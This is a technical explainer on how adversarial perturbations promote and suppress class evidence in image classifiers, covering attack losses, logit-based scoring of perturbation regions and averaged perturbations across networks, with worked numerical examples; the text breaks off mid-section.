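# How adversarial perturbations promote and suppress features in image classifiers

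## Classifiers, adversarial perturbations and what "feature" means

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Most are neural networks, which learn to choose the label by training on labelled pictures. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a picture that makes the classifier choose the wrong label, although a person would still choose the right one. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named the altered pictures "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). In one demonstration, they altered photographs that AlexNet, an early deep network, had labelled correctly until it labelled every one an ostrich. The changes averaged about 0.65% of the pixel range.

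A perturbation can cause a misclassification by lowering the correct class's score (suppression), raising another class's score (promotion), or both. The distinction matters when repairing a classifier, because protecting the evidence for the correct class may help little against a perturbation that adds evidence for a different one.

### From pixels to probabilities

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, three per pixel, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. The network passes this list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights, adds constants and applies a simple nonlinear function, most often a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A layer's outputs are called its activations. In a convolutional network, they form a stack of maps, one per channel, and each map shows how strongly one filter responded at each place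 in the image. Below, "unit" means one channel and its map.

The last layer turns the final activations into one raw score per class, the logit. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the logit of class $c$ as a dot product, $z_c = w_c \cdot h$, where $h$ is the list of final activations and $w_c$ the list of weights for that class. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

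$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The classifier returns the class with the largest probability, which is also the class with the largest logit. Suppose the true class of a picture is "cat" and the logits are 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for truck. The probabilities are then 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The margin is the logit of the true class minus the highest other logit, which is 2 in this example. A negative margin means a wrong prediction.

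### The perturbation and its budget

An attack adds a perturbation $\delta$ to an original image $x$ to produce $x' = x + \delta$. It is untargeted if any wrong label will do and targeted if the attacker picks the wrong label in advance. In both cases, the size of $\delta$ must stay within a budget $\epsilon$. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the three measures of size in common use. The $L_0$ size is the number of pixels that differ. The $L_2$ size is the Euclidean length of $\delta$, which can stay small when many pixels each change a little. The $L_\infty$ size is the largest change to any single number in the image, so every pixel may change by up to $\epsilon$. Carlini and Wagner add that none of the three perfectly measures what people see as similar.

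Budgets under different norms can't be compared directly. A perturbation that moves every value of a 224-by-224 image by 8 steps on the usual 0–255 scale has an $L_\infty$ size of 0.031 on the 0–1 scale and an $L_2$ size of about 12. The scale also varies between papers. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, give $\epsilon$ in steps out of 255 and call 32 larger than is typical for attacks on networks, while Carlini and Wagner report everything on the 0–1 scale.

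Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a linear score, $w \cdot x$, to explain why such small changes have an effect. If each of $n$ inputs changes by $\epsilon$ with the same sign as its weight, and the weights have average absolute size $m$, the score grows by $\epsilon m n$. With 150,528 inputs, $m = 0.001$ and $\epsilon = 0.03$, it grows by about 4.5. If the signs were random and every weight had size $m$, the typical change would be $\epsilon m \sqrt{n}$, or about 0.012. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for small changes to add up in the same way. Szegedy and colleagues had already compared random and chosen changes on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A classifier was still right 51% of the time under random noise strong enough to make the digits hardly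 readable, but 0% of the time under chosen perturbations with about a sixteenth of that noise's standard deviation.

### One-step and many-step attacks

An attacker who knows the network's weights (a white-box attacker) can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image: a list of how much the network's error would change for a small change in each pixel value. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, $L(x, y) = -\log p_y$, which is large when the network gives the true class $y$ a small probability. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes one step:

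$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y))$$

The sign function discards the size of each gradient entry and keeps its direction, so nearly every pixel value moves by the full budget. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes both the untargeted attack and a targeted version, in which the attacker replaces $y$ with the target class $t$ and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

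Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the move with a smaller step $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi\left(x^{(k)} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{(k)}, y))\right)$$

Here $\Pi$ moves any value that has left the budget back to its edge. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started this procedure from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were nearly the same. They took this as evidence that PGD is about as strong as an attack using only gradients can be. The end points lay far apart, at angles close to 90 degrees. If many unrelated perturbations of one image do about equal damage, the split between promotion and suppression measured for one may not hold for the others, so scoring several restarts and reporting the spread is worthwhile.

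Another family of attacks fixes the outcome and minimises the size of the perturbation. Carlini and Wagner search for the smallest $\delta$ that makes the target's logit the highest, and a parameter, $\kappa$, sets how far it must exceed the next highest. With $\kappa = 0$ the search favours images that are only just misclassified, with margins close to zero. The size needed depends a good deal on the target. On MNIST, with the objective they found best, every attack succeeded, and the average $L_2$ size was 1.94 for the easiest target of each image, 3.47 for a random target and 6.03 for the hardest. They regard an untargeted attack as a quicker, often less accurate way of trying every target and keeping the closest. For scoring, the target class of an untargeted attack is the wrong label the network gives.

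Adversarial training is a widely used defence. It runs such an attack on the training images during training and trains the network on the altered images with their correct labels. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, counts it among the most promising defences but says that it reduces accuracy.

### Suppression and promotion as parts of the margin loss

In *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured the two effects as changes in logits. For a whole perturbation, suppression is the fall in the true class's logit, $z_y(x) - z_y(x')$, and promotion is the rise in the target class's logit, $z_t(x') - z_t(x)$. If the target is the strongest rival of the true class both before and after the attack, the margin falls by exactly the sum of the two.

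For the same cat picture, with dog as the target class, each perturbation in the table lowers the margin by 3, from 2 to −1.

| | Logits (cat, dog, truck) | Suppression | Promotion | Probabilities (cat, dog, truck) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 4, 2, 0 | – | – | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 |
| Suppression alone | 1, 2, 0 | 3 | 0 | 0.24, 0.67, 0.09 |
| Promotion alone | 4, 5, 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.27, 0.73, 0.005 |
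| Both equally | 2.5, 3.5, 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.26, 0.72, 0.02 |

The probabilities of cat and dog are almost the same across the three attacked cases, but the truck's probability distinguishes them. It rises to 0.09 when the cat's logit falls and drops to 0.005 when the dog's logit rises. Under promotion alone, the cat's probability drops from 0.87 to 0.27 although its logit is unchanged, because softmax divides by a sum that now contains a much larger dog term. A fall in the probability of the true class is therefore not evidence of suppression. Veerabadran and colleagues give the usual description of the two kinds of attack: an untargeted attack lowers the probability of the correct class, and a targeted one raises the probability of a chosen class. That is right about probabilities, but an untargeted attack can succeed by promotion alone, and how much an attack promotes or suppresses depends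 on the gradient of its loss.

Suppression and promotion may not add up to the loss in margin when the target class is not the original runner-up. Suppose an attack raises the truck logit from 0 to 5 and leaves the other two unchanged. Promotion is 5, but the margin falls by only 3, because the first 2 units of the rise only bring truck level with dog. In such cases, suppression and promotion add up to the drop in the gap between the true and target logits, which here goes from 4 to −1.

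Logits are also ambiguous, because adding the same constant to every logit changes no probability. The logits 1, 2, 0 and 4, 5, 3 therefore describe the same prediction. Compared with the original picture's logits, however, the first set looks like pure suppression of cat and the second like promotion of both dog and truck. One remedy is to subtract the average logit from each set before comparing. The "suppression alone" case then becomes a suppression of 2 and a promotion of 1, with the same total. Xu and colleagues use raw logits, which works as long as the analyst states the choice and checks how the other classes' logits changed.

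### Three meanings of "feature"

Logits show that the evidence changed. To find out which evidence, researchers look at features, and they use the word for three different things.

In the first meaning, a feature is a pattern in the image. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function $f$ that takes an image and returns a number, such as how furry the image is. If each image $x$ has a label $y$ of +1 or −1, the feature is useful when $y \cdot f(x)$ is positive on average, and robust when that average stays positive after an attacker picks the worst allowed perturbation of every image. A feature with an average of 0.6 on clean images and −0.2 under attack is useful but not robust, because the attack reverses its relationship with the label. This definition makes it possible to measure how far perturbations within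 a given budget can reverse the patterns in a dataset. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) describes a masking effect, which corresponds to suppression, and a generation effect, which corresponds to promotion and adds features of a different class. It reveals recognisable shapes, such as a frog, by averaging the perturbations that several networks produce for one image.

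The formal definition is broad enough that a feature can belong to the image or to the network. Ilyas and colleagues treat the activations just before the last layer as a network's features. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) calls a feature a property of the classifier but also uses the word for the information in the image that the classifier measures. This distinction matters because a perturbation may change an activation without adding or removing any pattern that is predictive in the data. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", which are flaws specific to one set of weights.

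In the second sense, a feature is a hidden unit. The analyst runs the clean and attacked images through the network and compares each unit's activation map. In an attack that changed the classification of an image from table lamp to studio couch, Xu and colleagues found that deep units responding to lamps became less active while units responding to sofas became more active. This comparison measures how sensitive identifiable parts of the network are, at each layer and location, and a defender can switch those parts off.

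The third meaning is a direction in activation space. If a layer has 512 activations, any list of 512 weights defines a direction, and the reading along it is the weighted sum of the activations. A single unit is the direction with one weight of 1 and the rest 0. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) argues that networks generally represent features as directions that need not line up with units, partly because a network can store more features than it has dimensions (superposition). The class weights $w_c$ are also directions, so we can measure how much a push towards one class changes the reading for another, and to some extent predict this from the weights before running any attack.

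Whether a perturbation appears to change a feature can depend on whether the feature is defined as a single unit or as a direction across units. Suppose a layer has two units with values 3 and 1, and a feature lies along the direction (0.6, 0.8), giving a reading of 2.6. A perturbation that changes the units to 2.2 and 1.6 alters both noticeably but leaves the reading at 2.6. The reverse can happen in a layer of 512 units. If every unit shifts by only 0.05 in the same direction, the reading along a direction that weights them all equally changes by 1.1.

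Evidence is mixed on how much attention single units deserve. Szegedy and colleagues compared the images that most excite single units with those that most excite random combinations of units, and found that the two sets looked equally coherent. But Elhage and colleagues argue that applying an activation function to each unit separately makes features more likely to align with units, and they point to clean curve-detecting units in the early layers of the vision network InceptionV1. Szegedy's comparison covered only the top-ranked images, so it is weak evidence about how a unit responds to other images. Units are a reasonable place to start, provided the analyst checks what else a unit responds to before naming it.

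### The order of work

An analysis starts with the choice of attack, since everything measured later depends on it. The record should include the norm and its scale, the budget, the loss, whether there was a target and how the analyst chose it, and the number of steps and restarts. Stevinson and colleagues, for example, used 50 steps of size $\epsilon/4$ with 5 restarts. The analyst next scores the attack by recording the logits of all classes before and after it, and then calculating the share of suppression and promotion that each part of the image contributes. Tracing the change through units and directions is worthwhile only after scoring, because the scores show which classes to look for.

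The fourth step is to plot robust accuracy, the share of images the network still classifies correctly under attack, against the budget $\epsilon$. A larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so accuracy under the best possible attack cannot rise as $\epsilon$ grows. If the measured curve rises, the attack has missed successful perturbations, perhaps because of gradient masking (gradients that are useless to the attack), and the scores taken at those budgets are also suspect.

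NIST notes that the field has a history of publishing defences that were tested against weak attacks and then broken by stronger ones. It calls for testing defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. The scoring must also be repeated on the defended network, because a defence that blocks promotion may still let an attacker cause the same margin loss through suppression.

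## How the attack's objective divides its effort between promotion and suppression

A gradient attack changes an image to raise or lower a loss, which is a function of the logits. The derivative of the loss with respect to each logit acts as a weight, giving the direction and strength of the push on that logit. For the common losses, these weights depend only on the logits, so we can compute them without looking inside the network.

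### The weights in cross-entropy

Written in logits, the cross-entropy loss of an image with true class $y$ is

$$L = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The first term contributes −1 to the derivative for the true class and nothing to the others. The second contributes $e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$ to every class, which is that class's probability. The weights are therefore

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_y} = p_y - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = p_i \quad (i \neq y)$$

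Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, use these weights to write the gradient with respect to the image as a weighted sum of the gradients of the separate logits:

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \,\nabla_x z_i$$

Suppose a model gives three classes the probabilities 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and the first class is the true one. An untargeted attack raises the loss, so its weights on the three classes are −0.10, +0.08 and +0.02. All of the suppression falls on the true class, and the promotion is split 80 to 20 between the two wrong classes. An attack that targets the third class instead lowers $-\log p_t$, which reverses the signs and puts the target in the place of the true class. The weights become −0.90, −0.08 and +0.98, so all of the promotion goes to the target, while 92%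 of the suppression falls on the true class and the rest on the second class.

The targeted weights are almost ten times larger, but this makes little difference to an attack that uses only the sign of the gradient, because the sign doesn't depend on the overall scale. Only the weights' relative sizes matter, unless the model is so confident that the weights fall to zero.

Both sets of weights sum to zero for any probabilities, because adding a constant to every logit changes neither the probabilities nor the loss. Cross-entropy therefore always puts as much total weight on raising logits as on lowering them. Targeted and untargeted attacks differ in how many classes share the weight in each direction.

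The proportions change as the attack proceeds. If the untargeted attack brings the probabilities to 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05, the weights become −0.55, +0.50 and +0.05, and the leading rival's share of the promotion grows from 80% to 91%. An untargeted attack therefore tends to concentrate on promoting one class, even though none was specified. If the targeted attack brings the probabilities to 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60, the weights become −0.10, −0.30 and +0.40. Three quarters of the suppression then falls on a class that is neither the true class nor the target, which an analyst who records only those two classes' logits would miss.

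### Margin losses and losses with a single logit

The margin loss of Carlini and Wagner uses two logits at a time. Its untargeted form is the negated margin, so the weights are +1 for the highest wrong logit, −1 for the true one and zero for the rest. In the targeted form, the attacker minimizes the highest non-target logit minus the target logit, so the target has a weight of +1 and the highest non-target class has −1. That class is the true class at first, but the −1 moves to another class if its logit becomes higher. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that promotion and suppression both stop once the target's lead exceeds $\kappa$.

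The table gives the weights of several objectives for the same three probabilities, with positive numbers for logits that the attack pushes up.

| Objective | True class (0.90) | Runner-up (0.08) | Third class (0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, untargeted | −0.10 | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| Cross-entropy, targeted at the third class | −0.90 | −0.08 | +0.98 |
| Margin, untargeted | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Margin, targeted at the third class | −1 | 0 | +1 |
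| Difference of logits ratio, untargeted | −0.10 | +0.26 | −0.17 |
| True logit against the average logit | −0.67 | +0.33 | +0.33 |
| True logit only | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Target logit only | 0 | 0 | +1 |

Croce and Hein proposed the difference of logits ratio, which divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits so that rescaling the logits can't affect the attack. The division also makes the attack push down the third-highest logit, because doing so widens the gap in the denominator. At the start of this example, 64% of the downward push falls on the third class and only 36% on the true class. As the margin shrinks towards zero, the weight on the third class disappears and the weights on the other two become equal and opposite.

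The last two rows of the table show a purely suppressive loss and a purely promotive loss, each of which uses a single logit. *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration* (2024) points out that the weight in a target-only loss stays the same size throughout the attack, whereas the weights in targeted cross-entropy shrink as the target's probability approaches 1. The weights in the single-logit losses don't sum to zero, so an attack can improve either loss by shifting several logits in the same direction, even if this has little effect on the prediction.

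Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Logit Margin Matters*, tracked the leading logits of 50 attacked images on ResNet-50, a standard image network. The target-only loss kept raising the target's logit and its lead over the other classes, but over many steps it also substantially raised the logits of the strongest other classes. Under targeted cross-entropy, the leading logits all rose quickly, the target's lead levelled off, and then the logits fell together while the lead stayed the same. Measuring that attack at the peak would therefore show more promotion than measuring it later, with no difference in the lead.

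A cleaner way to isolate suppression is to lower the true logit relative to the average of all the logits. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*, derived a loss that does this by subtracting the average cross-entropy over all classes from the cross-entropy for the true class. The logarithms cancel, leaving $-z_y$ plus the average logit. With $K$ classes, the weights are $1/K - 1$ for the true class and $1/K$ for each of the others. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, each wrong class therefore has a promotion weight of 1/1,000, regardless of its probability.

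Zhang and colleagues compared this loss with the usual ones on 1,000 images, attacking ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255. All three untargeted attacks below fooled the network every time but left the logits in very different orders.

| Loss | Average final rank of the true class, out of 1,000 | Average original rank of the class that replaced it |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 391 | 21 |
| Cross-entropy | 753 | 160 |
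| True logit against the average | 1,000 | 571 |

Attacks with the margin loss usually ended in a class that already ranked near the top, as expected from the loss's single +1 weight. Attacks with the loss that spreads promotion evenly pushed the true class to the bottom of the ranking and ended in almost any class. These ranks don't show how far the true class's logit fell, because a class can also drop in rank when others rise.

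Zhang and colleagues showed that dividing the logits by a very low temperature before the softmax turns cross-entropy into the margin loss, while dividing them by a very high temperature turns it into their own loss. In the three-class example, the runner-up's share of the promotion falls from 94% at a temperature of 0.5 to 80% at 1 and 59% at 4. An analyst can therefore change the temperature to vary how concentrated the promotion is while keeping the rest of the attack fixed.

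### Why equal weights need not give equal changes

An attack can raise the target's logit without lowering the true class's logit, even when its loss weights the two equally. The attacker changes pixels, and can move the logits only as far as the image and the network allow. Suppose an image has three pixel values, the gradient of the target's logit is (2, 1, −1.5), and that of the true class's logit is (0.5, −0.2, 0.1). The margin loss weights the two logits equally, so the attack follows the difference, (1.5, 1.2, −1.6). A sign step of size 0.1 raises the first two values and lowers the third. The target's logit rises by 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 1.5) = 0.45, and the true class's logit also rises slightly, by 0.1 × (0.5 − 0.2 − 0.1) = 0.02.

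The larger gradient dominates because this image offers many ways to add evidence for the target with small changes, but few to remove evidence for the true class. Xu and colleagues give an example from a real network, in which a Carlini-Wagner attack changed an image's classification from badger to computer. Most of the perturbed regions mainly promoted the target, according to the promotion-suppression ratio, which compares the two effects in each region.

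The stronger of the two pushes can also send the attack in the wrong direction. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a single input that the attacker may move by up to 2 in either direction. In one direction, the true logit falls steeply, but the rival's logit falls too and the prediction doesn't change. The successful perturbation lies in the other direction. The gradient of the rival's logit alone points toward it, but the gradient of the margin points away from it because the true logit dominates the margin's gradient.

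Ma and colleagues attacked five adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using each half of the margin loss separately: lowering the true class's logit or raising the highest wrong logit. On a network with standard adversarial training, either half alone did worse than the full loss, as expected. On the other four, raising the highest wrong logit alone caused misclassification more often than the full loss did. In one example from these four, the margin loss barely changed in the direction that lowered the true logit and grew sharply in the opposite direction, so an attack could succeed there while the true logit went up.

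Label smoothing appears to be one cause. It spreads some of each training label's probability evenly over the wrong classes, which tends to flatten their logits and leave only small gradients for promotion. When Ma and colleagues trained an otherwise ordinary network with label smoothing, its accuracy under PGD rose from 0% to 10.86%. Accuracy returned to 0% under an attack that used each half of the loss alone and then both together. Someone who scored only the PGD perturbations of such a network would underestimate the importance of promotion.

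### Recognisable patterns in averaged perturbations

The weights describe the push on the logits, but they don't tell us what the perturbation looks like. A single network's perturbation usually looks like noise. Dennis Menn and three colleagues, in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, suspected that recognisable patterns lay underneath, hidden by noisy gradients and by the fact that each network learns only some of the useful features. They attacked the same image on many networks, added slightly different random noise to each copy of the image, and averaged the resulting perturbations:

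$$V(x) = \frac{1}{mn} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \sum_{j=1}^{n} V_i\left(x + N_{ij}(0, \sigma^2)\right)$$

Here $V_i$ is the perturbation from network $i$ and $N_{ij}$ is the added noise. The ImageNet experiment used 270 networks and 10 noisy copies, or 2,700 perturbations per image. Averaging leaves anything the perturbations share at full size, but it divides the typical size of independent noise from $N$ sources by $\sqrt{N}$. That factor is about 16 for the networks alone and at most 52 if all 2,700 perturbations have independent noise.

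The main experiment covered 200 ImageNet photographs from 20 classes and three attacks that use gradients: the basic iterative method (PGD without the random start), the Carlini-Wagner attack and DeepFool, which treats the network as linear, steps towards the nearest class boundary and repeats. The team also tried two random-search attacks that don't use gradients, the Square attack on 40 images and the One-pixel attack on 10. They also ran the gradient attacks on CIFAR-10 and the MNIST digits.

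In the untargeted attacks, the averaged perturbation resembled a photographic negative of the object, showing, for example, the outline of a shark. This is the masking effect, which lowers the contrast of the parts that identify the shark. It appeared with all five attacks. The averaged perturbations from the three gradient attacks were also much more alike than the perturbations made with a single network. Within the outline of the object, their cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.43 to 0.64, compared with 0.13 to 0.31 for the single-network ones.

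To measure how recognisable the patterns were, the team inverted and rescaled the perturbations and asked people to choose among the 20 class names. For perturbations made with the basic iterative method, people chose the original image's class 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. VGG-16, a network not used to make the perturbations, identified the class 56% of the time, but only about 5% of the time when the perturbations came from a single network.

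The averaged perturbations were also strong attacks. The team took the sign of each one, scaled it to 0.02 on the 0–1 pixel scale, and tested it on four networks outside the 270. Average accuracy fell from 81.8% to 13.2% for the basic iterative method, while random changes of the same size had no effect. Perturbations made on ResNet-50 alone reduced ResNet-50's accuracy to 0% but left average accuracy on the other networks at 63.3%. Averaging therefore made perturbations much better at fooling networks not used to create them, but slightly less effective than a direct attack on a known network.

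The team next tested whether the recognisable part caused the drop in accuracy. They used hand-drawn outlines to split each perturbation into an object part and a background part, then applied each separately at the same strength. The object part reduced accuracy to between 32.2% and 37.0%, depending on the attack, while the background part left it between 60.6% and 69.0%, despite covering a larger area. When they repeated the test without the added noise and raised the strength to 0.1, accuracy fell as low as 11.3% with the object part but never below 61.4% with the background part.

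This is good evidence that perturbing the object matters more than perturbing its surroundings. It is weaker evidence that the visible pattern is responsible, because the outline was a stand-in for the pattern and everything inside it counted as recognisable. Taking the sign also makes faint and strong parts of the perturbation the same size, so the networks received a different picture from the one people had labelled. A scrambled perturbation within the same outline would have been a useful comparison. An earlier version of the work, *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (Menn, Feng and Lee, 2022), came closer to testing the pattern itself by setting all the below-average values to zero. The stripped perturbation still made ResNet-50 label a wallet as a mailbag, but the paper gives only examples of this and no overall rate.

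Neither the added noise nor the limits of the pixel scale created the patterns. The patterns also appeared without the noise, though less clearly. The team did not force attacked images back into the range 0 to 1, because doing so makes a perturbation look more like the original picture.

The generation effect appeared mainly in targeted attacks. When the target for a Siamese cat was "tiger", the averaged perturbation turned the fur orange, strengthened the stripes and changed the eyes from blue to orange. A hen with the target "cock" gained a larger, redder crest and brighter feathers. The team chose closely related classes because the patterns for distant ones tend to cancel out when averaged. A car can be made to look like a snake in many ways, for example, and the way differs between networks. The evidence for generation in photographs therefore consists of a few chosen examples, and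 there was no recognition test like the one for masking.

That cancellation can also make masking look more dominant than it is. Menn, Feng and Lee noted that masking is easier to see because every network has to remove the same object, whereas new features can take many forms. Suppose each network's perturbation has a suppressing part and a promoting part of equal length. The suppressing part is the same for all networks, but the promoting part points in one of ten orthogonal directions, each used by a tenth of the networks. Averaging leaves the suppressing part unchanged and shrinks the promoting part to $1/\sqrt{10}$, or 32%, of its length, so an even split would look like a preference for suppression of about three to one. Untargeted attacks are especially prone to this distortion because different networks may have different runner-up classes. The clear masking in the averages is therefore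 compatible with a good deal of promotion in each perturbation.

In the MNIST results, untargeted attacks still promoted features of another class. Averaged perturbations of a "1" contained a blurred "4" under the basic iterative method and a clear "7" under the Carlini-Wagner attack. The 100 networks shared one architecture and differed only in their starting weights, so they may have agreed on the rival class more often than more varied networks would. We also can't equate masking features with suppressing logits, because fading out a frog's markings could raise the logit for "chameleon" as well as lower the one for "frog". The team reported accuracies and labels but not the logit changes.

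*Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) provides some later support for the general finding. As the researchers optimised perturbations against more networks at once, the perturbations became easier to interpret and better at fooling other models.

### Choosing an attack to study

The choice of loss should depend on the question being studied, and success rates are a poor guide to it. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) reports that success rates with cross-entropy and the margin loss typically differ by a few percentage points or less. Attacks using Zhang and colleagues' three losses all succeeded every time but produced very different rankings.

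Zhang and colleagues' loss is the best starting point for studying how a network loses the true class, because no single rival gets much of the promotion. To study how evidence for a particular wrong class arises, the attack should be targeted, with the same target for every restart and every network. Both a related target and a distant one are worth including, since Menn's examples come only from related pairs. A targeted margin loss suits a comparison of the two effects because it starts with weights of equal size on the true and target classes, so any imbalance in the first step's logit changes comes from the image and the network. In later steps, the analyst needs to check whether the −1 weight has moved from the true class to a third class.

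Whichever loss is used first, running each half of the margin loss separately is a quick check. If raising the rival's logit alone succeeds on images where the full loss fails, the network is vulnerable to promotion that the main attack didn't find, and the main attack's scores will understate that vulnerability.

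## Scoring which parts of a perturbation promote and which suppress

The logit changes for a whole perturbation show only its total promotion and suppression. To locate these effects in the image, Xu and colleagues undid the perturbation in one small region at a time and recorded how far the true and target logits moved back. This works for any attack because it needs only the original image, the attacked image and the network's logits.

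### Removing one region at a time

The analyst first divides the image into a grid. For ImageNet photographs, Xu and colleagues used squares of 13 by 13 pixels, the same size Xu, Liu and colleagues used in *Structured Adversarial Attack* (2018). Inception-v3, one of the two networks they tested, usually takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, which gives 529 regions.

Let $\delta_i$ be the part of the perturbation inside region $i$, with zeros everywhere else. Subtracting it from the attacked image $x'$ restores the original pixels in that region and leaves the rest of the attack in place. The region's suppression score is the amount by which the true logit recovers, and its promotion score is the amount by which the target logit falls:

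$$S_i = \max\left(z_y(x' - \delta_i) - z_y(x'),\ \xi\right), \qquad P_i = \max\left(z_t(x') - z_t(x' - \delta_i),\ \xi\right)$$

The floor $\xi$ is a small positive number that replaces any zero or negative score. The sum $S_i + P_i$ is the region's sensitivity, and the promotion-suppression ratio compares the two parts:

$$r_i = \log_2 \frac{P_i}{S_i}$$

Xu and colleagues call a region promotion-dominated if its ratio is above 1, which means that it promotes the target more than twice as much as it suppresses the true class. A region with a ratio below −1 is suppression-dominated, and one in between is balanced. They chose these cut-offs to make the pictures easy to read, and others would be just as valid.

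Suppose the attacked image has a true logit of 6 and a target logit of 12. Restoring each of three regions in turn gives the following scores.

| | True logit | Target logit | Suppression | Promotion | Ratio | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked image | 6.0 | 12.0 | – | – | – | – |
| Region A restored | 9.0 | 11.4 | 3.0 | 0.6 | −2.3 | Suppression-dominated |
| Region B restored | 6.5 | 8.0 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 3.0 | Promotion-dominated |
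| Region C restored | 7.5 | 10.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.4 | Balanced |

Region B matters most to this attack, with a sensitivity of 4.5, compared with 3.6 for A and 3.5 for C. The ratio alone wouldn't show this because it doesn't depend on the size of the effect.

A region that affects neither logit gets the floor value $\xi$ for both scores, so its ratio is exactly 0 and it counts as balanced. Xu and colleagues displayed only the top 70% of perturbed regions by sensitivity, which should remove most of these cases. The floor can also hide the fact that a region works against the attack. If a region raises the target logit by 0.5 but raises the true logit by 2, its ratio is 9.0 with $\xi = 0.001$ and 2.3 with $\xi = 0.1$. The region counts as promotion-dominated either way, although removing it would raise the target logit by 1.5 relative to the true logit. The differences before flooring are therefore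 worth keeping.

### Perturbation strength as a guide to importance

Xu and colleagues tested whether the strongest parts of a perturbation are also the most important by scoring attacks on 5,000 ImageNet images against ResNet-101 and Inception-v3. They used the iterative fast gradient sign method (IFGSM, also called the basic iterative method), the Carlini-Wagner attack, and two attacks that favour sparse perturbations. The elastic-net attack (EAD) penalises the total absolute change as well as the $L_2$ size. The structured attack, from the 2018 paper, penalises changes region by region, so it leaves many regions almost untouched.

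The correlation between sensitivity and the $L_2$ size of the perturbation in each region was strongest for the structured attack and weakest for IFGSM. This is expected because a sign step changes unimportant pixels by as much as important ones. A strength map therefore gives some indication of sensitivity for an attack that minimises the size of its perturbation, but little for a sign-based one.

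Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting Attributions and Interactions of Adversarial Attacks*, reached a similar result with a different method. They divided each image into 64 regions and measured a region's importance by estimating how much smaller the perturbation could be when the attacker was allowed to use that region. They then compared maps of importance and of perturbation strength between an $L_2$ attack and an $L_\infty$ attack, using an overlap score that is 1 for identical maps. Across twelve combinations of network and dataset, the average overlap was 0.68 to 0.76 for importance and 0.47 to 0.67 for perturbation strength. The two attacks seem to depend on mostly the same parts of the image even when their perturbations look different, although each average came from only ten images.

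### Comparing the scores with class activation maps

A class activation map is a heat map of the image regions that count most towards a given class. The original version applies to networks that average each channel's final activation map over all locations before computing the logits. Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*, write the value for class $c$ at location $j$ as

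$$F_j(x, c) = \frac{1}{u} \sum_k w_{c,k} A_{k,j}$$

where $A_{k,j}$ is the activation of channel $k$ at that location, $w_{c,k}$ is the weight connecting the channel to the class, and $u$ is the number of locations. Adding up the map over all locations gives the logit of the class, apart from any constant term in the last layer. The map is therefore a way of dividing the logit among locations, and an analyst can draw one for any class, including classes that the network didn't choose.

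Xu and colleagues drew the maps for the true and target classes before and after each attack. In their examples, the attack weakened the most important region of the true class's map and strengthened the important region of the target's. The region scores fitted this pattern, with suppression-dominated regions mostly where the original image had supported the true class and promotion-dominated regions where the attacked image supported the target. Balanced regions appeared where the two maps overlapped. When the team changed the target for a picture of a Japanese spaniel from "acoustic guitar" to "desktop computer", the promotion-dominated regions moved too.

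*A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) similarly describes a newer sparse attack as replacing key regions of the original class with features of the target. That description best fits balanced regions, where the same change removes evidence for the true class and adds evidence for the target.

To go beyond examples, Xu and colleagues measured how much of a perturbation falls in the important part of a map. They marked the top 30% of locations with a mask $B$, which is 1 inside that area and 0 outside, and computed an interpretability score:

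$$\mathrm{IS}(\delta) = \frac{\lVert B \circ \delta \rVert_2}{\lVert \delta \rVert_2}$$

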